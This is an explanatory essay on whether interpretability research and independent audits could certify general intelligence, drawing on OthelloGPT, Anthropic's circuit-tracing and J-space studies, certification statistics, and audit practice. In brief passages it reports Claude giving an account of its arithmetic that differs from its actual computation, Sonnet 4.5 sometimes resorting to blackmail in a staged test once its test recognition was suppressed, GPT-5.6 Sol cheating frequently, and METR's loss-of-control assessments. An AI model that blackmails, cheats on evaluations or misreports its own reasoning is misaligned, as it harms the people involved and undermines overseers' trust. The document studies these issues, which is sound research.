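To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues altered its activations mid-game so that the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. The network then predicted the legal moves for the altered board with an average of about 0.1 errors per position, compared with about 2.7 without the intervention. The method also worked for boards that no legal sequence of moves could produce, so the network could not have been recalling positions from its training. Nanda and two colleagues later found that a simpler probe worked if it classified discs as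 "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

Many people took this as proof that a network can build a model of a world from text alone. But in 2024 a LessWrong post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, examined how the network computed the state of the board and found many neurons that each applied a rule for a small local pattern, rather than a single procedure for flipping discs. One rule might apply when a player has just moved to square A4 and the two neighbouring squares are occupied. Together these rules produced the right board nearly every time.

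The two findings are compatible because one concerns what the network represents and the other how it computes that representation. The network has a model of the board and uses it to choose moves, which supports the view that prediction can lead to more than surface statistics. But it updates the board with something like the large collection of partial rules that makes exam results so hard to interpret, so its nearly perfect play is weaker evidence of a general method. This also suggests looking for failures in positions where the local rules conflict or where training provided few examples.

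Each study covers only part of a small, single-task network. The probes and interventions show that the network's internal representation of the board affects its predictions, but they don't explain every step, and the 2024 post describes only some of the neurons. Nobody can infer from an Othello network how much of a commercial language model consists of local rules.

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, give a clearer example of a network that predicts well without having learned the underlying law. They trained a network of about 100 million weights on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted new orbits very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, and examined how it generalized from a limited number of examples.

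According to Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The network predicted forces poorly, although it should have needed little help to predict them if it had organized its knowledge of orbits around this law. The researchers used a program to find the formula that best fitted the network's predictions. For each sample of solar systems, the program returned a different complicated formula with no physical meaning. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a reference model that had access to the true state of each system.

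Orbits can be predicted without Newton's law of gravitation. Johannes Kepler described the planets' ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a network can continue an ellipse from its earlier points. But Newton's law can also be used to calculate how fast an apple falls, which Kepler's rules for planets can't. The orbit study therefore weakens claims that accurate prediction shows a grasp of principles that would apply elsewhere.

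Vafa and colleagues changed the network's weights through further training and observed its new behaviour, without examining its internal workings. Their method tests the whole network for one kind of knowledge but doesn't identify the procedure it uses. The network might also have encoded Newton's law in a form that a little further training couldn't bring out. Even so, knowledge in that form would be hard to use, because a general law is supposed to make the next task easier. This network was trained only on orbits. A language model is also trained on physics textbooks, so it could state Newton's law correctly and still fail to use it when continuing a series of positions.

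### How Claude adds, and how it explains its adding

Large language models are far too big for the analysis that explained the clock network, so researchers trace one small piece of behaviour at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They built a simplified copy of the model from components that are easier to interpret, identified which ones influenced the answer, and checked their account by intervening on the original model.

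They found two paths working side by side. One estimated the size of the sum. The other worked out the last digit exactly, using components that responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Together, the two results determine the answer. For example, if the sum is somewhere from 88 to 97 and ends in 5, it must be 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the correct method that children learn at school, and Claude could have learned the explanation from its training text, but the tracing did not find that method. The study shows that a fluent explanation of a correct method can describe a different procedure from the one that produced the answer. Because Claude gave its explanation after the answer, the study does not show that reasoning a model writes out before answering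 is also inaccurate.

This finding is mixed evidence about general ability. The last-digit path is a lookup table, but it works for the last column of any sum. The researchers also found the same 6-and-9 component active in text that did not look like arithmetic, such as a list of references where a journal's year could be worked out from its volume number. This reuse is some evidence that the model does not memorize each type of question separately.

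The estimating path is less reassuring. For two-digit numbers, an estimate only has to be accurate to within about five, but for 20-digit numbers, a last digit and a rough size would leave most of the digits undetermined. Claude would need another method, and the tracing of 36 + 59 doesn't show whether it has one.

The traced circuit is also a tiny part of the model. Anthropic's researchers wrote that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even when it succeeded, it captured only a fraction of the computation, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person hours to understand. The successes also over-represent the parts of Claude's behaviour that have simple explanations, because those are easier to trace.

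### One internal workspace for many tasks

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) reports a result that bears more directly on generality. Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, studied several Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They took their idea from a neuroscience theory that many specialized processes run separately in the brain, and that information becomes available for deliberate use when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read.

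They looked for patterns of activity that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activity of layer $\ell$ at position $t$ in the text, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the activity of the last layer at the same position or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in $h_{\ell,t}$ would change $h_{\text{final},t'}$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over positions and 1,000 prompts, which filters out effects peculiar to one text. From this the researchers obtained one pattern for each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. They call the method the *Jacobian lens*, and they call the combinations of these patterns that it can detect the *J-space*.

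One prompt read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer, 8. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. On 50 prompts that required a similar unstated step, swapping the patterns produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

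Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then counts its legs. If the "spider" pattern simply contained a little of the pattern for 8, both swaps should have worked at the same depth. The lens also showed Opus 4.5 working through (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in order, reaching 21, then 42, and finally 49.

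The most important experiment for a claim of general ability tested whether different tasks use the same representation. The researchers replaced the model's representation of France with that of China during prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to fit China. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) points out that one edit would have changed at most one of the answers if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question. This is evidence against a pure patchwork, in which every type of question has its own rules and stored facts.

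The swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials (40%) across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. The researchers could not tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the workspace or the lens was set up to detect them in the wrong form.

The researchers also showed directly that a network can hold information without using it. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish, and the lens found "Spanish" about equally often whatever the task. They then replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model now said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in the language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A probe would have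 detected the language in every case, even though the pattern affected only some of the answers.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in roughly the right places, but the lens showed no sign that it was counting characters. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the numbers appeared in the lens, and altering them changed the answer. The model must have tracked the length in both cases, but someone who relied on the lens alone would have concluded that it did so only when asked.

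Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten most active J-space patterns at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. With the heaviest removal, accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell almost to zero. Scores on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, hardly changed. This weakens the case for citing such exams as evidence of general intelligence, because a model can apparently pass this one without the activity it needs for flexible reasoning. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held what the workspace would otherwise have held.

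The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations, and it typically contains about 25 active patterns at a time. It matters more for reasoning than that percentage suggests. The researchers split the representation of an unstated step into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61% of trials, and swapping the outside part changed it in 28%. When they also held the J-space fixed, swapping the outside part changed the answer in 6% of trials.

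But most of what the network does remains unexplained, including nearly everything in the first third of its layers. The lens can only identify concepts that correspond to a single word or part of a word, and it doesn't show how they relate to one another. For example, it can list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing whether the model has connected them. Some of its lists make no sense to the researchers. The researchers also can't predict which tasks will need the workspace, so they don't know how much of the model's ability depends on it.

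In a test of conduct rather than ability, Anthropic used the same technique to examine how far the result depends on the model recognizing the test. The staged scenario tempts an AI to blackmail an executive. Sonnet 4.5 normally behaved well, while the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed the patterns corresponding to those words, the model sometimes resorted to blackmail.

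Anthropic ran all of these experiments on its own models, whose weights outsiders do not have. The company did invite criticism. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces two of the commentators, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, as developers of the theory behind the study. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write that the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions, as they discussed it with one of its authors. Anthropic also released its code, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Other researchers can therefore check whether the method works and whether open models have a similar workspace, but they need Anthropic's cooperation to repeat the experiments on Claude.

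## Could interpretability ever certify general intelligence?

Even researchers with full access to a model's weights can try only a limited number of interventions on it. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a November preprint, calculates how many interventions are needed to establish a claim about a network's mechanism and identifies claims that no number of interventions can establish. The paper doesn't discuss AGI, but its results help show what certifying it by examining a model's internals would require.

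### The price of a claim about mechanism

To "certify" a claim, in their sense, is to follow a rule that rarely endorses it when it is false. If the permitted error rate $\alpha$ is 0.05, the rule may endorse a false claim at most 5% of the time, whatever the true mechanism is. The hardest false case to exclude is a mechanism that makes the claim false but responds to interventions almost exactly as the real one does. He and colleagues measure how far away the nearest such mechanism is with an *information distance*:

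$$D^* = \max_w \inf_{\theta'} \sum_a w_a\, \mathrm{KL}(P^a_{\theta} \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'})$$

Here $\theta$ is the real mechanism, and $\theta'$ ranges over all mechanisms that would make the claim false. $P^a$ gives the probabilities of the possible results of intervention $a$, and $w_a$ is the share of the experiment devoted to that intervention. KL is the average amount by which one result shifts the log odds towards the real mechanism.

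If $D^*$ is zero, the experiment cannot separate the real mechanism from one that falsifies the claim. A valid rule will then certify the claim at most 5% of the time, however long the experiment runs. If $D^*$ is positive, any rule that is sure to certify the claim eventually needs, on average, at least this many interventions:

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the numerator is about 3. A distance of 0.01 therefore requires about 300 interventions, and a distance of 0.0001 about 30,000.

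For example, suppose researchers claim that altering a certain circuit changes a model's answer as predicted more than 90% of the time. The nearest falsifying case is a circuit that succeeds exactly 90% of the time, so the cost depends on how far the true success rate is above that:

| True success rate | $D^*$ | Minimum average number of interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.071 | 42 |
| 95% | 0.017 | 180 |
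| 91% | 0.00057 | 5,200 |
| 90.1% | 0.0000056 | 540,000 |

Near the threshold, halving the gap roughly quadruples the cost. A claim can therefore be true and still be too expensive to certify.

### Identical behaviour, different organization

He and colleagues built two systems of four noisy on-off units. In one, every unit takes input from the other three, so activity can loop back. The other is a chain in which each unit copies the one before. If an experimenter sets the input and reads the output two steps later, the output matches the input about 58% of the time in both systems, from every starting state. Repeating this test therefore cannot distinguish the systems, but recording a single unit in the middle gives odds of 20 to 1 on which system it is after about 17 trials.

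The first system has 0.28 bits of *integrated information* and the second has none. One contested theory identifies this quantity with consciousness. He and colleagues use it as a test case for measurement, not as a measure of intelligence. The systems' outputs match only at that delay, so reading them at other times would distinguish the two. But the researchers prove that for any fixed delay, every network of this kind with loops can be matched by a larger loop-free network that behaves identically. Block's table illustrates a similar point about behaviour, but nobody could build it, whereas these systems are tiny.

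Incomplete white-box access can be almost as uninformative. When the experimenters left one of the four units unrecorded and watched a single step, any valid 95% interval for the integrated information had to cover at least 84% of the possible range on average, and more trials would not narrow it. Outsiders could be in the same position if a developer disclosed most of a model's activity but withheld the relevant part.

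Trained networks differ internally too. He and colleagues trained 30 small networks to read a string of zeros and ones and keep track of whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, so a tester who saw only their scores could not tell them apart. The researchers then had each network read two strings, transplanted the activity of some units from one reading to the other, and checked whether the output followed the transplant. In ten networks, the smallest set of units that made the output follow more than 90% of the time had two units. In nineteen it had three, and in one it had four.

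### What the audits certified

He and colleagues also audited seven openly available language models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were recalling a country's capital, completing a sentence with the right person's name, and answering a simple multiple-choice question. In the capitals task, they ran a prompt such as "The capital of France is", but replaced the outputs of a few *attention heads* (components that move information between positions in a text) with those from a prompt about another country. The intervention succeeded if the model ranked the other country's capital above the original one.

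Before the live tests, they registered claims of the form "some set of at most $k$ heads succeeds more than 90% of the time", with thresholds from 50% to 98%, and predicted a range for the number of interventions each claim would need. They certified 220 of the 223 claims they audited, using between 32 and 45,329 interventions per claim. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of the certified claims. The three claims they did not certify were all for the smallest model at the 98% threshold, where the best candidates succeeded 98.0 to 98.1% of the time and testing reached the limit of 200,000 interventions.

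Researchers more often measure a circuit's success rate on a sample of prompts and report whether it clears the threshold. In tests on six older models, circuits whose true success rate was half a percentage point below the threshold still passed 38% of the time with 100 prompts, and 16% of the time with 2,000.

The preprint proves the lower bound and the impossibility result, assuming that the experimenter has a finite set of possible interventions, each with a finite set of results. It also proves that an experimenter can reach the bound, but only in the limit as $\alpha$ becomes very small. The live audits needed a median of three times the bound. The circuit sizes and the 220 certificates are measurements, and the team ran each live audit only once. The preprint has not yet been peer reviewed, and the team plans to put its code in a public repository when the paper is published.

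The certified claims are also narrow. The capitals task used six sentence templates and 67 countries, so its certificates cover only prompts of that kind. They show that certain heads carry the answer at the last word of the prompt, but other parts of the network may have retrieved it earlier by a method the audit did not examine.

### What would the test look for?

Certifying general intelligence through interpretability would require a property to look for in a system's mechanism and a threshold for that property. Nobody appears to have specified either. Most definitions of AGI are based on what a system can do, and Chollet's is based on how efficiently it learns.

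*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC tests, comes closer than most to a criterion that interpretability could check. It points out that systems can reach the same score by different routes, and raises the question of whether a system's mechanism is to find a compact abstraction or to search for an answer using a great deal of computing power. But the survey's criterion, taken from the philosopher Leibniz, is whether a system can extract abstract principles from minimal data. A tester would normally apply that by watching the system learn, and it doesn't specify a pattern of activity to look for inside the network.

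Researchers might propose an internal property, such as a world model, a shared workspace or a procedure that serves many tasks, as a criterion for general intelligence. They would then face two questions listed in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), which are what makes a mechanistic explanation good and what determines the content of a representation. Two researchers could agree on every number inside a network and still disagree about whether some of those numbers represent the world.

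Researchers would also have to show that the property distinguishes generally intelligent systems from others. Doctors can check a new fever test on patients whose temperature they already know, but the only undisputed examples of general intelligence are people, and neuroscientists can't say which features of the brain are responsible for it. If researchers instead chose the property because it was common in machines that did well on broad tests, the doubts about those tests would also apply to the certificate.

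A module's name is a poor criterion for judging whether it performs a cognitive function. *Real Computation or Merely Naming?* (Peter Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of an AI agent system with 25 modules named after cognitive functions, such as "global workspace", "theory of mind" and "causal reasoning". The audit examined what each module computed and whether the result affected anything the system did. In 18 modules, the computed value never reached an output. The other seven were partial cases, and none of them influenced the system's decisions. The workspace module gave the same "consciousness score" of 0.3867 for 200 different contents, and the causal module identified the direction of cause and effect no better than chance.

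Some of the failures were easy to repair. A planning module solved one of 36 test problems as shipped and all 36 after the auditors fixed its wiring. In a second system, the code for measuring integrated information was correct, but a missing list entry disconnected it from its significance check, so it classified random noise as integrated.

The audit covers mainly one system, and AI agents produced the initial verdicts without a separate check of their reliability. Later intervention experiments contradicted none of those verdicts but covered only 11 of the 25 modules. The modules were also readable code around a language model, so an auditor can follow a value from line to line. Trained weights have no labels, so researchers supply the names, and readers may mistake a name like "world model" for a finding. For both code and weights, a causal intervention can test whether the name fits.

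### Finding a shortcut and ruling out every shortcut

Suppose researchers agreed on a criterion, such as that a generally intelligent system must not depend on shortcuts. One example is enough to show that a system uses a shortcut, but showing that it uses none means excluding every possibility. He and colleagues find the same difference in the cost of claims about circuits. To certify that some small set of heads is sufficient, they need only one set that works. To certify that no smaller set is sufficient, they have to reject every smaller set, and the minimum costs add up:

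$$\sum_i \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D_i}$$

where $D_i$ is the information distance for candidate $i$ alone. If each of 1,000 possible shortcuts has a distance of 0.01, excluding them all takes about 300,000 interventions, while confirming a single real one at the same distance takes about 300. In the language models, rejecting every single head at the 90% threshold took 672 to 2,560 interventions, and rejecting every pair took roughly 110,000 to 330,000.

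These totals are large but not prohibitive. The greater difficulty is that nobody has a complete list of shortcuts, or of the tasks on which they might appear. A second network could match the audited one on every listed task, including in its internal activity, but use a shortcut on a task missing from the list. No experiment confined to the listed tasks could distinguish the two networks. $D^*$ is therefore zero for the claim "this network uses no shortcut on any task", and it stays zero however many tasks researchers add to the list, as long as some are missing.

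Someone with the weights could see that the second network's weights differ, but this would not reveal how the networks behave on inputs that nobody has tried. He and colleagues note that there are too many prompts to enumerate, so researchers must rely on samples even when they can see the whole model. A mathematical proof could cover untried inputs, as it does for the chip that adds, but it would need an exact statement of what the network should do, and nobody has one for "almost all cognitive tasks".

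A more modest claim avoids the problem. If testers could draw tasks at random from an agreed source, they might certify that a system uses a general method on at least 95% of the tasks in that source. If the true figure were 99%, this would take at least about 120 tasks on average. But someone would have to determine whether the method was general for each task tested, and interpretability is far from making that routine. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) observes that most successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, whereas many claims of AGI concern agents that work for hours with changing tools and information.

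Finding a shortcut is therefore easier than proving that none exist, but it can still take a lot of work. The 220 certificates took about 335,000 live interventions, while the searches and pilot tests that proposed the candidates took about eight million, though those were easier to run. Finding a shortcut also refutes only the claim that a system never uses one. People use shortcuts too, and a system that used one on a few tasks could still meet a definition of general intelligence that requires success on almost all tasks.

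Critics who deny that a system has a general mechanism face the same difficulty, because they would have to rule out every possible candidate. Researchers can easily overlook one, as they did at first with the networks that multiply on a clock.

### Several perfect explanations of one network

More than one explanation of a network's mechanism may pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could list the possible circuits. One network computed "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. People can describe this operation in several ways, such as "at least one input is 1, and they are not both 1" or "the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse".

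Researchers studied a network with only two hidden layers of three neurons each and found 85 different circuits that each reproduced its answers perfectly. On average, each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations as a series of logical steps. The researchers also used causal interventions to search the network for two candidate procedures, and both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one. Training a network on several operations at once did reduce the number, at least up to four operations, so models trained on many tasks may have fewer explanations. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ drastically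 from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale has to show why.

The certificates of He and colleagues partly avoid this problem, because the claim "some set of two heads is sufficient" stays true even if several sets are sufficient. In five of the older language models, they checked all 10,296 pairs of heads in each model and found exactly one pair per model that passed the 90% threshold. A circuit's location can therefore be unique by a given standard, even if what the circuit computes remains an open question.

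Existing interpretability methods may not be able to determine which of two explanations of a network is true. For someone who only wants to know what the system can do, choosing between them makes no difference if they make the same predictions for every input. If they differ on some untested input, a tester can try that input. But someone who thinks that intelligence depends on the internal process itself needs to know which explanation is true.

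An explanation may also apply to only one version of a model. He and colleagues followed one language model through the second half of its training. Its accuracy never fell below 98.5%, but the smallest set of heads that passed a 95% threshold grew from two to three and then shrank back to two. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field has no coherent theory of when a finding about one model will hold for another. The paper also found consistent patterns of development across models trained from different random starting points, so some findings probably carry over. But without a theory to predict which ones, a company would have to repeat the audit whenever it updated its model.

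### Evidence without a certificate

An optimist can accept all this and still argue that certification is the wrong standard, since doctors, courts and scientists act on evidence that falls short of proof. Méloux and colleagues describe a similar, pragmatic view that an explanation need not be unique if it helps people predict or control a system. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

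Evidence about how a system works could be especially useful once the system has passed so many exams that another pass would add little. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 25% probability that a system uses a general method rather than a collection of partial rules. Researchers look for a single component that handles intermediate results in arithmetic, planning and language. They would find one 60% of the time if the system used a general method and 15% of the time if it used partial rules. Finding it would raise the probability of a general method from 25% to 57%, and not finding it would lower the probability to 14%. Either result would be useful evidence, though neither would certify general intelligence.

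The weak point is estimating the 60% and 15%, because researchers have explained too few networks to know how often a patchwork of rules happens to share a component. They could train many small networks, some with general methods and some without, and count how many of each kind share one, but they would still need a reason to think that the same rates apply to a commercial model. Published findings are also skewed towards mechanisms that are easy to trace, although registering claims before testing them, as He and colleagues did, makes it harder to report only the successes.

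It is also unclear how much interpretability adds to ordinary testing. Barez and colleagues note that interpretability methods use incompatible metrics and lack a standard evaluation. For safety work, they ask whether people could do the same tasks as well without these methods. Researchers could ask the same about claims of general intelligence by having two teams, one with white-box access and one with black-box access, predict which unfamiliar tasks the same model will fail. If the white-box team did no better, its knowledge of the mechanism would be a poor reason to change confidence in the model's generality.

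## What could an independent audit or expert panel establish?

Outsiders could run that comparison only if a company gave one of the teams access to its model's weights, which companies seldom do. Casper and colleagues found in early 2024 that the known external audits of leading proprietary models had relied on black-box access, with at most a little information about how the developer had built the system. The field had no widely adopted norms for such audits. Casper and colleagues want auditors to get more access and to disclose what access they had, because a clean result means little to readers who don't know what the auditors could examine.

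Their paper concerns audits for harms such as discrimination or dangerous knowledge, where a single clear example can be enough to show the harm exists. A claim of AGI covers almost all cognitive tasks, so an auditor has to find out how widely the system succeeds and whether its successes come from ability. Some kinds of access therefore matter more than in a safety audit, and others matter less.

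### What each kind of access would answer

| Question about the claim | What the auditor would do | Access needed | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system really get these scores? | Repeat the tests and add new ones | Black-box | Whether it can do tasks nobody tried |
| Could it do better? | Fine-tune it (train it a little further) on tasks it failed | White-box, or a service for training it remotely | Whether the training brought out an ability or taught one |
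| Does it work as the developer says? | Run causal interventions | White-box | Whether the explanation holds for other tasks and versions |
| Had it seen the questions? | Search the training data for them and their sources | Outside-the-box | Whether similar questions taught it a pattern |
| Did people help? | Read the logs of its work | Outside-the-box | Help that nobody logged |

In 2021, while lobbying over a draft of the EU's AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated, but it is mostly right for claims that are only about performance. An auditor who wants to know whether a system can draft a contract learns more by having it draft several than by reading its code.

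Google's argument fails when the auditor needs to know what produced the answers. With black-box access, an auditor cannot separate a model from the filters and other software around it. A company could pass difficult questions to a second model, or even to a person, and the auditor would see only a good answer. If the claim concerns the whole service, only the person would undermine it. A developer who knows the questions in advance can also train the model to answer them correctly without fixing the underlying weakness, so auditors need their own questions.

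Casper and colleagues recommend fine-tuning as a way to search for harmful abilities that a developer has tried to remove, but it can also reveal ordinary ones. Suppose a system fails at tax returns but does them well after training on a hundred examples. The auditor could check whether the examples taught it the task by giving them to a weaker model. If the weaker model improves just as much, the examples probably taught the task. If only the stronger model improves, it either had the ability already or learns faster, and under Chollet's definition fast learning would itself be evidence of intelligence. Developers can spend weeks or months finding settings that make fine-tuning work well, so an auditor who has the weights but not the developer's code may get a poor result and wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability.

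Causal interventions could test claims about mechanism, such as ARC Prize's statement that Astra builds symbolic world models. White-box access can also help rule out some rival explanations of a score. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their political views. An auditor who only asks questions can collect examples of the model behaving well. But if no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model will not tailor its answers.

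The same reasoning could apply to a model that might recognize tests. If its internal activity were the same during tests and ordinary work, recognition could not explain its scores. But simple classifiers could tell the two apart in the six models from the earlier study of evaluation awareness, so an auditor of those models could not use this argument. Even when a classifier fails, the activity may still differ in a way that the classifier is too simple to detect.

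The most common definitions of AGI concern performance, and to check a claim under one of them, an auditor would probably learn more from training data and logs than from the weights. OpenAI's definition requires "highly autonomous" systems, and a list of finished jobs does not show how autonomous a system was. Suppose a system completed 90 out of 100 jobs, and staff stepped in during 50 of the 100. It then completed between 40 and 50 jobs alone. In the other completed jobs, the staff may have rescued the work or merely corrected some spelling. Only the logs could show which, and an auditor can read them without understanding the network.

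### Security, trade secrets and cost

Developers have reasons to refuse this access. A thief who obtains the weights has the model, and a rival who sees the training data and methods can copy years of work. Casper and colleagues take the risk of leaks seriously, partly because a leaked model could help people do harm, and they describe several ways to reduce that risk.

Auditors could run experiments on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights, an arrangement Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. Whoever designs the arrangement has to decide which results an auditor may see. A small subset of the weights is unlikely to reveal much, but some quantities that look harmless, such as weights multiplied by their input activations, might let an auditor reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest letting developers object to particular requests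 and having someone else rule on the objections.

Auditors could also develop their experiments on a fully accessible mock model and mock data, then submit them to run on the real ones. This would suit a search for test questions in training data, because the auditor needs to see only the matches. The auditor would still have to trust that the developer searched all of the data. As a partial check, the auditor could also search for passages that the model can already recite. If the search did not find them, the archive would probably be incomplete.

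Some audits need more freedom than a remote service allows. Auditors could do that work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Confidentiality agreements and professional rules, like those that bind financial auditors, would add legal penalties for leaks. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers.

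Companies have already given outsiders some of this access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. They also gave METR a wide range of non-public information about the models' capabilities and how staff used and monitored AI internally. METR was assessing the risk from misaligned AI agents inside these companies, not checking for AGI. But a company that can share raw reasoning for that purpose would find it hard to argue that sharing it to support a claim of AGI is too great a security risk.

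Safeguards that protect model weights can also keep an unwelcome conclusion secret. OpenAI, for example, had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol. A better agreement would let the company remove trade secrets from a report, but not the conclusion, the list of failures or the description of what the auditors could access.

Cost is a weaker objection to auditing a claim of AGI than to routine audits, because companies rarely make such claims and a great deal can depend on them. Much of the money would go to paying people to do the same tasks as the system. If ten professionals each spent eight hours on each of 300 tasks, at a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, the human comparison would cost $2.4 million. That would be a large expense for a university but a small one for OpenAI, which agreed in 2025 to buy another $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft.

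### Who pays, who owns the questions and who picks the auditor

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, shows how an outside test can be less independent than it looks. The research organization Epoch AI created it, and OpenAI's model o3 then set a record on it. In January 2025, the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* revealed that contractors who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's funding. According to the post, most contractors believed that the questions and answers would stay fully private and that only Epoch would run the test.

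Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 questions, owned them, and had access to the statements and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 questions. OpenAI had also agreed verbally with Epoch not to train on the material.

No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke this agreement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that he believed OpenAI had reported its result accurately, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set, which was still in development. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu promised to give contributors to future projects clearer information at the outset about who was paying, who could see the data and how they would use it.

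A holdout set is a real improvement, but 50 questions can detect only a large problem. Suppose a model's true success rate is 60% on both the 250 questions OpenAI could see and the 50 it could not. Chance alone would often produce a gap between the two scores, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{250} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} \approx 0.076$$

or 7.6 percentage points. The gap would have to reach about 15 points before an auditor could rule out chance at the usual 95% level. Exposure that added ten points to a score could easily escape notice.

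Funding alone is probably the smaller worry. Companies pay the accountants who audit their books, and investors still find the audits useful because auditors must follow public standards and avoid conflicts of interest. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act sets rules for their independence. OpenAI's payments to Epoch caused more trouble because few people knew about them and because OpenAI also got access to the answers.

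Evaluators can also depend on companies for access and tokens, which METR acknowledges receiving from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others. An evaluator that expects to lose this support after a harsh report has a reason to soften its findings. METR does not seem to have done so for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, since it reported both that the model cheated frequently and that METR itself could not get a robust measurement. Still, it would be safer if an evaluator's access did not depend on the company's goodwill.

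The choice of auditor matters as well. Suppose each of five auditors has a 10% chance of wrongly confirming a false claim, and they make their mistakes independently. A company that hires all five and publishes only the most favourable report has a

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

chance of getting a false confirmation. No individual auditor has to be dishonest for this to happen. Companies could prevent it by registering each audit publicly before it starts, so that readers would notice if four reports never appeared.

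### Evaluators and laws concerned with safety

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. ANI reported that Anthropic committed to this and that Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. An embedded evaluator could read logs and watch tests as they happen, which would make it much harder for a company to show outsiders only its best runs.

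The pledges were part of a wider exchange about slowing AI development, which quickly led to a lawsuit. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers allege Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow down. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver. An agreement on how to test for AGI would differ from one on pace, but rivals may now prefer an outside body to write any common test.

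METR's work gives an idea of what such evaluators look for. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second risk-assessment exercise, from August to October 2026, and an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with its developer on 22 September. The exercise began before the pledges, so it does not show that the companies have carried them out. It also concerns the risk of people losing control of AI systems, and nobody asked METR to decide whether any of those systems was AGI.

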